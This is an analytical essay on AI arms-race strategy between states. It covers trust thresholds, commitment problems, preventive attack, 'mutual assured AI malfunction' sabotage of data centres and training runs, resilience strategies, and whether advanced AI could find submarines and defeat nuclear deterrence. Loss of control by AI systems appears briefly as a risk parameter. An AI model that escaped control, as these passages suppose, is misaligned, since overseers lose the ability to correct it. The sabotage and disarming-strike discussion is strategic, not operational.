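A cost that falls only on the racer has the same effect as extra danger. In Tan's model, a state has to pay to deploy its AI. With the figures used earlier, a state that expects the follower to keep more than about 34 per cent of the prize would rather follow, even if its rival is certain to go ahead. The one-time version of the RAND model leaves out this cost. That probably makes it too pessimistic, because a crash programme would take money and talent from other things a government wants.

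The model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* is even more favourable to a lone doubter, because a state that pauses can still win, and its AI is then safe. A racer that wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its AI. The model gives a formula for how bad a loss of control must be, relative to the value of winning safely, for a state to do better by pausing. For two equally capable states, the formula gives the following thresholds.

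| | If the rival pauses | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Winner takes all, little luck in the race** | 1.6 times | 8.9 times |
| **Winner takes 30% of that advantage, little luck** | Any cost | 2.0 times |
| **Winner takes all, twice as much luck** | 0.8 times | 2.2 times |

When its rival is racing, a state that believes in a decisive first-mover advantage pauses only if losing control would be about nine times as bad as winning would be good, while a state that doubts the advantage pauses if it would be twice as bad. Whether doubt on only one side can work therefore depends on whether a state's own caution still reduces the danger once its rival is rushing. In the RAND model it does not, but in reality it probably does to some extent, because a careful state might finish first and because two rushed projects can fail in more ways than one rushed project can.

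### Doubting governments that suspect each other

A government also has to guess what its rival believes. Two governments that both doubt a lead would be decisive will still race if each thinks the other believes it would be. Emery-Xu and colleagues raise the related possibility that a state that doubts small leads will settle the race might still cut corners on safety if it thinks its rival believes they will.

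*Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) shows how even a slight suspicion can cause an arms race. In its model, almost every government would prefer that nobody armed, but there is a small chance that the other side is an aggressive type that arms regardless. A nervous government arms because of that chance. A slightly less nervous one then arms because the other side might be either aggressive or nervous, and so on. Under some conditions, an arms race is the only equilibrium, however rare the aggressive type is.

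The trust threshold *g*/*c* shows how this would work in the AI race. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the rival is a believer who will race whatever happens. Any government that needs more than 95 per cent trust will then race too. If such governments make up about another 5 per cent of possible rivals, the chance of facing a racer rises to nearly 10 per cent, and governments that need more than about 90 per cent trust will also race. If the trust that governments need is spread evenly from zero to 100 per cent, this continues until all of them race.

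Widespread doubt stops the chain reaction at the first step. If every government except the believers needs at most 50 per cent trust, a 5 per cent chance of meeting a believer frightens none of them. But each side has to know that doubt is widespread, which is difficult. *Conflict Games with Payoff Uncertainty* describes how a player who is not hostile may be unable to rule out that the opponent is extremely hostile, or that the opponent thinks the player is.

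Talking can help even if nobody can enforce the promises. Baliga and Sjöström explain this with three types of government. A very tough one always arms. A normal one arms only if it is almost sure that the other side will. A fairly tough one wants to do whatever the other side does, so it most needs to know what that will be. In their equilibrium, the fairly tough government talks like a hawk, which makes the other side more likely to arm but removes any doubt about what the other side will do. The normal and very tough governments both talk like doves, because they mainly want the other side not to arm. When very tough governments are rare enough, such talk can cut the chance of an arms race from certainty to almost zero.

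Conciliatory words are therefore weak evidence of doubt, because a believer also has good reason to use them. Baliga and Sjöström's example of an insincere dove is Hitler, who agreed in 1935 to limit the German fleet to 35 per cent of the British one. They also warn that their results on talking do not apply to decisions to start a war when the perceived first-mover advantage is large, because each side may then want to strike even if it expects the other to hold back. The same limit applies to an AI race in which both leaders are above the 57 per cent threshold. Promises can reassure a government that would hold back if it trusted its rival, but these two would race even if they trusted each other completely.

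### Doubting the lead and doubting the technology

A leader can doubt a decisive advantage in two ways. One is to accept that AI will be enormously powerful but expect rivals to catch up quickly, or the front-runner to be unable to turn its lead into control. Soviet advisers reached a similar view of American missile defence in the 1980s, concluding that cheap countermeasures could defeat it. This kind of doubt reduces *A* − *B*, and with it *g*, but does not change the danger of a rushed project.

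The other kind of doubt is about whether AI will be so powerful at all. That also reduces *g*, but a less powerful AI is less able to escape control or help anyone build new weapons, so *c* may fall as well. If both fall by the same proportion, the trust required doesn't change. In the table below, each kind of doubt halves the quantities it affects.

| | *g* | *c* | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|---|
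| **No doubt** | 8 | 10 | 80% |
| **Doubts that a lead could be kept or used** | 4 | 10 | 40% |
| **Doubts that AI will be so powerful** | 4 | 5 | 80% |
| **Doubts only that AI is dangerous** | 8 | 5 | No amount is enough |

General scepticism about AI may therefore do little to calm the rivalry. A government that expects AI to be an ordinary technology fears both losing and hurrying less. The resulting race does less harm if the government is right, but exposes it to the full danger unexpectedly if it is wrong. Part of *c* might remain despite this scepticism, such as the risk of a war that begins because the rival overestimates AI, and the trust required would then fall a little.

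Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, make the same connection while granting, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. They reason that an AI able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten the existence of the state that built it if that state lost control. They also think a lead would be decisive only if capabilities grew extremely fast, which is when the risk of losing control is highest. In addition, a rival might attack the project, and whoever controls the AI might become too powerful for American democracy to survive. They conclude that states are in an assurance game, in which they would prefer mutual restraint and would race only if they expected others to.

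Katzke and Futerman are right that anyone who raises *g* should raise *c* too, and this is a good reply to advocates of racing who count only the prize. But their conclusion holds only if *c* ends up larger than *g*, and they deliberately take no position on how likely a loss of control is. If it is unlikely, the same belief can raise both numbers and leave the game a prisoner's dilemma. Their point about democracy also has a problem, because the people making the decision might be the ones who gain the power and may not count that as a harm.

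Part of *g* also comes from rivalry between the states, which neither kind of doubt changes. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that losing can hurt because the technology greatly strengthens the winner or because the two states are already bitter rivals. A state that lost a race to build the next fighter jet would be only slightly worse off, whoever won. By contrast, they presume that the United States would have taken fewer risks with the atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain instead of Germany. Doubt about AI weakens only the first reason, so American and Chinese leaders would still fear losing to a rival.

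### Whether ambiguity is itself the danger

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps sees uncertainty as the main danger in the AI rivalry. She compares the "extended period of technological ambiguity" before AGI arrives to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. A longer wait for AGI would leave the rivals exposed to miscalculation for longer. Once AGI arrived, she thinks, a government could use it to predict a rival's response to an action such as a blockade before ordering it.

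If that is right, it looks like a problem for anyone who hopes that doubt will calm the race, although a leader who doesn't know whether a lead would be decisive is in a different position from one who has concluded that it would not be. The numbers above show why.

Suppose two governments each put the chance of a decisive lead at 30 per cent. At that estimate, each will hold back only if it is at least 62 per cent confident that the other will too. If each knows that the other's estimate is also 30 per cent, mutual restraint is stable. Now suppose each still estimates 30 per cent but suspects that new evidence has moved the other to either zero or 60 per cent, with equal odds. A government at 60 per cent races regardless, so the chance that the other holds back is at most one half. That is below the required 62 per cent, so both race. They do so because each is less sure what the other believes,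 even though the average estimate of the danger is still 30 per cent.

So Kreps has identified a real danger, but it comes more from not knowing what the rival is thinking than from doubting the technology. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* supports this part of her case, noting that actors can interpret the same uncertainty so differently that one side's reasonable hedging looks like aggression to the other.

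Her remedy is less convincing. Most of the benefit she expects comes from openness, which speed does not provide. She assumes governments will be open enough to follow each other's progress through published tests, the computing power used and similar signs. But she acknowledges that openness creates its own prisoner's dilemma, in which a state that reveals its work may lose out to one that hides it. The incentive to hide is strongest for a government that believes in a decisive lead.

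The end of ambiguity may not be reassuring either. If evidence shows that a lead would not be decisive, the two governments need only 20 per cent trust. If it shows that a lead would be decisive, both race, and a fast race leaves little time to negotiate. Kreps also assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away. Miles Brundage, writing in the same collection, predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. On his timetable, the ambiguous period will be short whatever governments decide, and Kreps's reason for hurrying mostly disappears.

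In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, more uncertainty about the technology makes pausing easier, as the last row of the earlier table shows. The paper describes this as doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence, but in its equations one state always wins, so the uncertainty acts as luck in which state that is. Luck weakens the link between cutting corners and winning, so a state has less reason to take risks.

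Uncertainty about a rival's capability can make a race more or less dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that seeing each other's capability makes states safer except when small leads reliably win. They illustrate this with four historical cases. Hidden capabilities are dangerous when one state wrongly thinks it is far behind, as the United States did in the missile race of the late 1950s. They are safer when the states are in fact close. South Africa's secret nuclear weapons programme, for example, provoked no race with its rivals. Open capabilities are dangerous when they reveal a close contest, as the public launch of Sputnik did when it set off the space race. They are safer when they show a state that it is far behind, and most states that can see how far they trail the nuclear powers have stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

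The missile race is Emery-Xu and colleagues' best case for openness, but it is weaker than they suggest. In 1957, the US Air Force thought the Soviet Union was far ahead and might have hundreds of intercontinental missiles by 1959, and Khrushchev encouraged the idea. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the Soviet Union might have prevented a dangerous race by credibly revealing what it had. But by 1961 the United States had learned that the Soviet Union had only four such missiles to its own 40, and it still went on to build more than 1,000 by 1965.

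## Why the same belief gives a trailing state reason to attack

A state that has fallen behind can also try to stop the front-runner with a preventive attack, using force or sabotage now to keep its rival from becoming stronger later. Such an attack is more tempting if the trailing state believes a lead in AI would be decisive, because it then expects to be far weaker, or helpless, if it waits.

### Why the front-runner's promises don't help

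War destroys things that both sides value, so there should nearly always be a settlement that both would prefer to fighting. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives the commitment problem as one reason states sometimes fail to reach one. A state that is about to become much more powerful can promise not to exploit its new strength, but nothing will hold it to that promise afterwards. Its rival knows this and may prefer to fight while it still can. Robert Powell argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that several apparently different causes of war work this way. The danger arises when power shifts quickly and by a large amount compared with the losses from fighting.

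Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, with 20 of that value coming before AGI arrives and 80 afterwards. If they fight now, each has an even chance of taking everything, and each loses 15 from the war. Fighting is therefore worth 35 to the trailing state. An equal split would give each side 50, so both would prefer the split if it lasted.

But if AGI let the front-runner disarm its rival, the front-runner could take the whole 80. It can hand over only the 20 beforehand, which is less than 35, so the trailing state fights. The front-runner would promise more, perhaps sincerely, but it cannot make the promise binding.

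A smaller shift in power can make peace possible. If the trailing state would still have a 40 per cent chance of winning a later war, it could hold out for at least 17 of the 80 (0.4 × 80 − 15). With the first 20, that makes 37, which is more than it would get by fighting now. With these numbers, it fights only if it expects its chance of winning to fall below 37.5 per cent. A more damaging war also favours peace. If war did 40 in damage to each side, fighting now would be worth only 10, so the trailing state would do better to accept the 20 even if it then lost everything else.

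Doubt that the lead will be decisive also weakens the trailing state's reason to attack. Let *p* again be the probability that the lead is decisive, and suppose that if it isn't, the odds in a war stay even and the trailing state can insist on 25 later. Fighting now is better only if *p* is above 40 per cent, so a government that put it at 24 per cent, like the one in the earlier examples, would wait. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon doubts that AI will shift power this much.

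The front-runner can try to make its promises more believable. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, thinks rewards work best when they continue for as long as the other side behaves well. He adds that a state can reassure its rivals by staying vulnerable to punishment, provided they believe they could hurt it badly enough to restrain it. A decisive lead would take away their ability to do that. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* points out that leaders may also refuse to give up national autonomy even when coordination requires it, either on principle or because they fear looking unpatriotic.

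### When an attack would pay

A trailing state could stop an AI project without winning a war. Mueller's possible targets include laboratories, chip factories, data centres, power supplies, AI models and the people who build or finance them. An attacker could use missiles, cyberattacks, sabotage or assassination.

Let *L* be what the trailing state would lose if its rival gained a decisive lead, *s* the chance that an attack would prevent that loss, and *k* what the trailing state would lose by attacking, including through any retaliation. An attack is worthwhile if *p* × *s* × *L* is greater than *k*. A delay of only a few months would count towards *s* only if the trailing state could use it to catch up. The numbers in the table are invented.

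| | *L* | *s* | *k* | Attack pays if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Missile strikes on a few large sites** | 1,000 | 30% | 100 | 33% |
| **Missile strikes on many dispersed sites** | 1,000 | 8% | 100 | It never pays |
| **Covert sabotage that is hard to trace** | 1,000 | 5% | 10 | 20% |

Covert sabotage usually fails in this example, but an attacker loses so little by trying it that it could tempt a government too sceptical to launch missile strikes. Threats of retaliation do little to deter an attacker that expects to stay hidden. The threat of retaliation in kind may not deter even an open attack, since a state losing the race might welcome damage to both sides' AI industries. Mueller compares this to trading a rook for the opponent's queen.

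*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), a RAND study of these pressures, considers how large the expected shift in power is, how well the available kinds of attack would work, what the attacker would lose by using them, and whether conflict with the rival looks inevitable. According to a passage quoted in the newsletter Import AI, leaders would have to believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages for the odds of a preventive attack to be high. The odds rise further if leaders also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever develops and adopts AGI first. These beliefs include nearly all the claims behind a decisive lead.

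Even so, they put the overall probability of war low. Their framework suggests one reason. A government could be sure that a lead would be decisive and still find that any attack would either fail or have consequences it could not accept. Mueller gives other reasons for expecting deterrence to hold. Wars between great powers are obviously destructive, and leaders seldom knowingly take large risks when they go to war. Crippling the American AI industry, which is large and spread out, would take more than a few low-casualty strikes. These reasons apply much better to open attacks than to covert ones, and Mueller warns that a small attack can grow into a large war.

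The revised version of the RAND study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, examines three scenarios and finds that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The commitment problem may explain this. Once a state has AGI, it stands to lose if its rival catches up, and the rival cannot credibly promise to behave well afterwards. By then it would also know much more about what the technology can do, and might have better weapons. A trailing state that foresaw the leader's incentive to attack would have one more reason to act early.

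In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) is more pessimistic about sabotage. In his first game, the United States and China would both grow fastest if they cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does. He then adds the option of a pre-emptive strike and "wonder weapons", destabilising new weapons that come from AGI breakthroughs. Both additions make the rivalry less stable.

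More surprisingly, playing the game repeatedly does too. In Abraham and colleagues' model, the threat of later punishment could support restraint, but it is less useful if the winner of one round can prevent the loser from retaliating in the next. A believer in decisive leads would expect the winner to be able to do this. Cooperation may become possible again when Root adds shared dangers that build up over time, such as misuse and loss of control.

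Root's result is compatible with a low probability of war, because two states could sabotage each other's laboratories for years without going to war. Governments already spy on and hack each other, which is similarly hostile. It is less clear whether they would stop at sabotage if one of them thought it was about to lose permanently.

Because *p* is a belief, leaders might attack over a threat that isn't real. Japan went to war in 1941 out of strategic desperation, and Mueller thinks Chinese leaders facing a decisive defeat in the AI race might feel the same desperation. He therefore advises a front-runner with an insecure rival to avoid overselling AGI's military potential. The US government has limited control over such claims, since companies and individuals have strong incentives to exaggerate to attract investment.

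Import AI describes the resulting dilemma for people who advise governments. Telling leaders how powerful AI may become could make an attack more likely, but keeping them ignorant seems plainly wrong. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports RAND exercises in which participants who thought AGI would bring a first-mover advantage favoured more aggressive responses.

### Whether racing defeats itself

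Katzke and Futerman use the risk of attack to argue against racing. Advocates of racing assume that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage. To do that, it would have to defeat nuclear deterrence, so China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their survival. They might then risk a limited attack with cyber operations, conventional weapons or even tactical nuclear weapons, betting that Washington would not respond with all-out nuclear war. If they shared the racers' belief in a decisive advantage, they would have reason to attack before the project succeeded, because afterwards they could no longer deter the United States.

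Katzke and Futerman allow three exceptions: rivals might not understand what is at stake, the project might stay secret, or rivals might expect to win. The first contradicts the racers' own assumption that states are well informed. The second is unlikely for a project that would need so much computing power, and the third requires a close race, which the front-runner might lose.

A front-runner might also expect to finish before anyone can react. Katzke and Futerman's own premise that a decisive lead requires extremely fast progress gives this some support, because rivals would have little time to recognise the danger and organise a strike if the leap took only a few weeks. But rivals who share the belief can act before the leap, perhaps years earlier, while the data centres are still under construction. Speed therefore protects the front-runner only if its rivals are slow to recognise the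 threat or cannot decide when to act.

Whether the remaining risk is worth taking depends on the alternative to racing. Suppose the front-runner values reaching superintelligence at 100, mutual restraint at 60, losing the race at 0 and an attack that leads to war at −200. If the rival attacks in time with probability *h*, racing has an expected value of 100 − 300*h*. Racing is worse than mutual restraint if *h* is above 13 per cent, but worse than losing only if *h* is above 33 per cent.

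At 20 per cent, racing is self-defeating for a government that could get a reliable agreement, but not for one that expects its rival to keep racing regardless. Katzke and Futerman therefore have a good case for seeking an agreement, but a weaker one for stopping without it. They are optimistic about getting an agreement because they expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI, which would make inspection practical. Vaynman and Volpe's argument that military and civilian AI are often functionally identical seriously challenges that expectation.

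The front-runner's confidence can also make things worse, because a state that wrongly puts *h* at 5 per cent will race and may still be attacked. If it fears an attack, it may hurry and hide its work, which makes it look more dangerous to its rival.

The argument also assumes that the rival sees an attack as its best option. A government that expects to steal or copy the result has good reason to leave the front-runner's laboratories intact. Mueller thinks this might lead China to prefer espionage to attack. The prospect of stealing or copying the result removes much of the danger of war, but only if the rival doubts the lead would last.

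### Threatening to sabotage the front-runner

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang also expect rivals to attack, but they want to use that expectation to keep the peace. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI. Their 2025 report, *Superintelligence Strategy*, calls the idea "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. If one state tries to gain a monopoly on superintelligence, its rivals sabotage the project, for example by covertly degrading its training runs or physically damaging its data centres. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME article by proponents of MAIM, argues that states may never try if they expect sabotage.

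Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* sets out three premises that deterrence by sabotage requires: superintelligence would let the United States attack anyone without fear of reprisal, China would rather risk war than accept this, and the United States would rather give up some AI development than fight China. The last two are in tension. The belief that superintelligence would bring domination makes China's threat credible, but if American leaders share that belief, they will see giving up superintelligence as a very large concession and be less willing to yield. Making sabotage mutual is meant to solve this problem, because the United States could accept stopping if it was confident that it could sabotage a Chinese project too.

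Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither side could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He also thinks intelligence on the other side's progress would be too unreliable to justify starting a war, especially as there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) likewise argues that progress is harder to observe than MAIM's proponents acknowledge.

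In reply, AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* points out that intelligence agencies and military cyber commands already routinely spy on rivals' AI and prepare cyberattacks on their data centres. It adds that Chinese analysts are probably as alert to AI's strategic importance as American ones. This is a good reason to expect both sides to have some means of sabotage, but it doesn't show that they would agree on when a project had become dangerous enough to attack. Without such agreement, a state could unknowingly pass the point at which its rival would attack.

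Critics at RAND have also called the threat "unilateral and coercive". The same reply calls sabotage self-defence, on the grounds that a bid for dominance through superintelligence can itself count as an act of war. Each government would probably apply that reasoning to the other's project but not to its own, as is usual in a security dilemma. Calling the attack defensive would not make it less alarming to the state under attack.

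The comparison with the Cold War is also flawed because, as Mazarr notes, nuclear peace came from secure second strikes, whereas MAIM depends on a constant readiness to strike first. In Jervis's terms, MAIM would leave both states in a world where offence has the advantage. Mazarr fears a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other's research with near paranoia. He adds that whoever reached superintelligence before being hit could then block the other side's attack, so the threat of sabotage is also a reason to finish sooner.

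The most believable kinds of sabotage may also be the weakest deterrents. In the example above, the front-runner lost 200 if there was a war. If sabotage only destroyed investment worth 20, racing would be worth 100 − 120*h*. A government that thought it would otherwise lose would race unless it expected sabotage to succeed more than 83 per cent of the time. A supporter of MAIM could reply that sabotage doesn't have to deter anyone if it reliably stops the project, but it would then have to work repeatedly against a rival that learns from each attempt.

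MAIM depends on leaders continuing to believe that a lead would be decisive. A government that thought it could accept second place would have little reason to risk war by attacking a data centre, so its threats would not be believed. To keep its threats credible, each side has to keep insisting that the other's success would be intolerable. The threat of sabotage lowers a state's chance of winning the race without reducing the value of winning, and it may convince sceptical governments that there is a decisive advantage to win.

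### Making second place survivable

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a strategy to make losing the race less dangerous. They think the expectation of an overwhelming and lasting first-mover advantage could drive an all-out race that endangers the United States. Their strategy would make the American AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways of countering an adversary's fast-improving AI weapons. They want the country to avoid disaster however AI develops and to keep its options open, rather than to win the race or slow it down. They model the strategy on the developments that stabilised the superpowers' nuclear rivalry.

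This strategy reduces *L*, the loss from coming second. Suppose a state's preparations cut that loss from 1,000 to 300. Missile strikes on a few large sites would then never be worthwhile, because their expected benefit would be at most 90, less than their cost of 100. Covert sabotage would be worthwhile only if the state put the chance of a decisive lead above 67 per cent, compared with 20 per cent before. The state would also have less reason to race. Rideout gives leaders grounds to doubt that any lead would be decisive against them, whereas MAIM depends on their fear of a decisive lead.

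Mazarr proposes a similar strategy, called "Resilient Equilibrium", which adds formal promises not to attack the other side's AI, better intelligence, and enough investment to avoid falling far behind. He expects superintelligence to emerge unevenly and through many small steps, so no state will have a single moment when it can disarm another. He accepts that perceptions will matter at least as much as reality, but thinks leaders will see that progress is gradual and be calmer for it. The governments of 1914 misjudged their own weapons, which is a reason to doubt that leaders will judge AI correctly.

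Second place may also be more tolerable than it looks because the winner is exposed to the harms of its own technology. RAND (2026) argues that the value of AI will depend on how much benefit remains after accidents, misuse and social disruption. A state that adopted AI more slowly but handled these problems better could end up ahead of one that adopted it first.

One objection to Rideout is that it assumes preparation can make second place survivable, which would be false if superintelligence could defeat any defence. A defender of the strategy can answer that the loser only needs to remain able to do the winner unacceptable harm, not to match it. For nuclear powers, that depends on whether AI could make a disarming strike feasible.

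Resilience is also expensive. Mueller acknowledges that a state pays most of the cost of protection in advance, that an attacker can choose among the remaining weak points, and that private companies may resist measures that reduce their efficiency. But the same measures would help against terrorists, criminals and AI systems that escape control, which Mazarr considers more likely dangers than a sudden shift in power, so the spending would not be wasted even if no state ever gained a decisive lead.

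More troublingly, a front-runner's defences could frighten its rival. A trailing state that believes in a decisive lead may see its ability to sabotage the front-runner as its last protection, and dispersing and hardening the data centres would remove that ability. In the table above, dispersal cuts the chance of a successful strike from 30 to 8 per cent, after which attacking is never worthwhile, so the trailing state has a reason to attack before the work is complete. This is another commitment problem, in which the approaching shift in power comes from hardened sites and spare capacity instead of AGI.

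Mueller acknowledges that a state cannot maximise both its protection and the vulnerability that would reassure its rival. He thinks most protective measures are fairly harmless because they add little offensive power. The walls around a data centre do add little, but a rival that expects to be disarmed fears the AI inside them.

Rideout also reassures only the state that adopts it. American preparations would make coming second easier for the United States to bear, but would not reduce what China stands to lose. While the United States is ahead, they would discourage a Chinese attack mainly by making it less likely to succeed. China would fear losing less only if it became more resilient itself. A front-runner that wanted to avoid an attack would therefore have an interest in strengthening its rival's defences, including the survivability of its rival's nuclear forces. That policy would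 be hard to justify in Washington.

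## Could advanced AI disarm a nuclear rival?

A nuclear power that falls behind in AI has less to fear if its weapons would still deter a state with far better AI. James Fearon, in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, uses North Korea to show how much protection such weapons give today. North Korea has about 7 per cent of the population of the United States, a tiny economy and thousands fewer warheads, yet the United States cannot safely invade it and has failed to make it stop building nuclear weapons. Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares a nuclear crisis to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk, so a weak state can outbid a strong one if it cares enough.

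AI would end this protection only if its owner could disarm the rival through a first strike, a missile shield or the two together.

### The case for a disarming advantage

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of a couple of years in superintelligence would be enough to disarm a nuclear rival, because billions of automated scientists would make a century of military progress in less than a decade. He compares this advantage to that of the American-led coalition in the 1991 Gulf War, which had a technological lead of 20 to 30 years over Iraq and lost 31 tanks while destroying more than 3,000 Iraqi ones.

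Aschenbrenner expects better sensors to find road-mobile missile launchers and even the quietest submarines. Millions or billions of mouse-sized drones could slip into a country and sabotage its nuclear forces. Robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. Superhuman hacking might shut down a military without its own superintelligence. There could also be entirely new inventions, such as a way to deactivate nuclear weapons remotely.

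*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, gives a similar list, including a "transparent ocean" in which submarines can no longer hide. It also distinguishes a "strategic monopoly", in which a state no longer has to fear a rival's nuclear weapons, from "subnuclear dominance", in which it still does but could, for example, wreck the rival's infrastructure with a cyberweapon. The Gulf War is evidence only for subnuclear dominance, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner's example of missile defence has the same weakness. He cites an Iranian attack on Israel in which the defenders stopped 99 per cent of about 300 missiles. If the missiles had carried nuclear warheads, the three or so that got through could each have destroyed a city.

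*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) makes the most detailed engineering case that advanced AI could disarm a nuclear rival. The attacker would have to keep its rival from launching on warning, destroy all the rival's submarines, mobile launchers and silos, intercept whatever survives, and overcome the taboo against using nuclear weapons. Pimpale thinks this is physically possible but has so far been too expensive. Radar satellites can sometimes detect the wake of a moving submarine. Laser satellites could detect even a stationary one to a depth of about 200 metres in clear weather, and underwater drones could then follow it. Tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit would be ready to stop surviving missiles. Very accurate missiles with small warheads might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, which could weaken the taboo. Pimpale expects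 that AI could make such hardware ten times cheaper to develop and build by the mid-2030s.

Pimpale's own figures make that saving look optimistic. At the two rocket companies he examines, making and launching the product directly accounts for 31 to 51 per cent of spending. If AI did all the research and administration for nothing, these direct costs would remain, and total costs would fall only to between a third and a half. Reaching a tenth would require direct costs to fall by roughly 70 to 80 per cent as well. Pimpale does argue that many components are expensive mainly because of the engineering and testing behind them. But his example of a cheap missile shield assumes a hundredfold drop in the price of an interceptor, from $10 million to $100,000, while the missile it stops still costs $1 million. A tenfold drop would only make the interceptor cost the same as the missile.

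### Thousands of steps and no rehearsal

Fearon's main objection is that a disarming strike needs an enormous number of things to go right at once, and nobody can rehearse it. Suppose an attacker has an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 20 hidden launchers. The chance of destroying all 20 is 0.99²⁰, or about 82 per cent, which leaves about an 18 per cent chance that at least one survives.

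The attacker can improve these odds by attacking every launcher twice or adding a missile shield. The table shows the chance that at least one weapon gets through, assuming one weapon per launcher.

| | 1 launcher | 20 launchers | 200 launchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One attempt at each** | 1% | 18% | 87% |
| **One attempt, plus a shield that stops 90% of surviving missiles** | 0.1% | 2% | 18% |
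| **Two independent attempts at each** | 0.01% | 0.2% | 2% |

So the number of steps alone doesn't determine whether an attack would succeed, because an attacker with cheap hardware can afford many second attempts. A second attempt helps only if the two attempts fail for different reasons. If the sensors have mistaken a decoy for a launcher, a second missile sent to the same place will miss the launcher too.

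A shared cause of failure also changes the kind of risk an attacker takes. Suppose the strike can fail only if the rival has fooled the whole sensor network, and the chance of that is 1 per cent. The strike then has a 99 per cent chance of destroying all 20 launchers and a 1 per cent chance of destroying none. A leader would face a much smaller chance of retaliation, but any retaliation would come from the rival's entire force.

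The argument is also weaker for small arsenals. Britain normally has one missile submarine on patrol, so an attacker would have to hunt down only one. Fearon limits his claim to states that have arranged their forces well.

The lack of rehearsal seems to deserve more weight than the number of steps. Engineers can test a missile or a sonar separately, but they can't test thousands of them together against an enemy who is trying to deceive them. An AI's estimate of success would therefore depend on simulations. Suppose it forecasts a 98 per cent chance of success, but the leader thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the simulation is badly wrong and the true figure is 20 per cent. The leader should then put the chance of success at about 82 per cent. A long record of correct forecasts on other subjects would justify some extra trust, though the rival would be working to make this forecast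 wrong.

### Finding what a rival wants to hide

A commander can toss a coin in private to decide where to send a launcher, and Fearon points out that no AI could predict the result from the information it has. But the launcher can still be observed. Half an hour after it was last seen, a launcher driving at 60 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 30 kilometres, an area of about 2,800 square kilometres. If the attacking missile needs only ten minutes to arrive, the area shrinks to about 310 square kilometres. If satellites can follow the launcher continuously and the missile can change course, moving at random hardly helps. Random movement works better for submarines, which are harder to keep track of.

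Decoys also make the attacker's job harder. Suppose 20 launchers are hidden among 180 convincing copies, and the attacker has enough missiles to hit 100 objects. On average, ten real launchers will survive even if every missile hits its target.

Edward Geist argues in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023) that computers cannot be counted on to lift the fog of war, however powerful they become. One of his two reasons, as Lin (2025) explains in the review *More Data Is Not the Answer*, is that the data may be false. To decide which reports to ignore, an analyst needs a theory of how the enemy is deceiving the sensors, but any data used to build that theory may also be false.

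Geist's other reason comes from computational complexity, the study of how the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size. An attacker has to combine readings from many sensors, called sensor fusion, and work out which arrangement of enemy forces would explain them all. In a simplified case where each sonar contact could be a submarine or a decoy, 30 contacts have about a billion possible arrangements, and 100 contacts have more than a million trillion trillion. Extra sensors can rule out some arrangements, but they also add data to reconcile. Geist argues that the work grows faster than anyone can add computing power.

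Lin notes that this result holds for the worst case, and real battlefields may be easier. A good program wouldn't check a billion arrangements one by one, and approximate answers can take far less computing than exact ones. *Complexity no Bar to AI* objects more generally that such arguments overlook the extra resources an AI could use and how much a small advantage in intelligence can be worth.

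But an approximate answer is less useful for a disarming strike than for most military tasks. An attacker that found 19 of 20 launchers could still lose a city to the last one. The defender can also try to create the worst case for the attacker. It knows its own weapons better than the attacker does and can test decoys against simulated attacks, which is where Geist thinks AI would help most. Hendrycks and colleagues list AI-generated deception as a superweapon, but a state could also use it to protect its launchers.

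Lin recalls that in 1996 the head of the US Air Force, General Ronald Fogleman, predicted that by 2025 it would be possible to find and target anything moving on the earth's surface. That date has passed, and submarines and mobile launchers can still hide. But the forecast failed while research moved at a human pace, and Aschenbrenner expects AI to speed research up.

Some limits would apply at any pace. Geist and Alvin Moon discuss constraints from complexity theory and physics in *What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do* (2025), which Fearon cites to support his own list. Fearon adds that an AI cannot forecast events that depend on countless small interactions it cannot observe, such as next week's lottery draw. These limits rule out an all-knowing AI, but they don't show that finding a dozen submarines is impossible. A submarine disturbs the water and makes some noise, which a better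 sensor might detect.

### Getting a bomb past a shield

Fearon considers near-perfect missile defence even harder than a disarming strike. If one surviving submarine fires 100 warheads, a shield that stops each one with 99 per cent probability has about a 37 per cent chance of stopping them all. The retaliating state can also add decoys, or use hypersonic missiles and orbital weapons that change course unpredictably.

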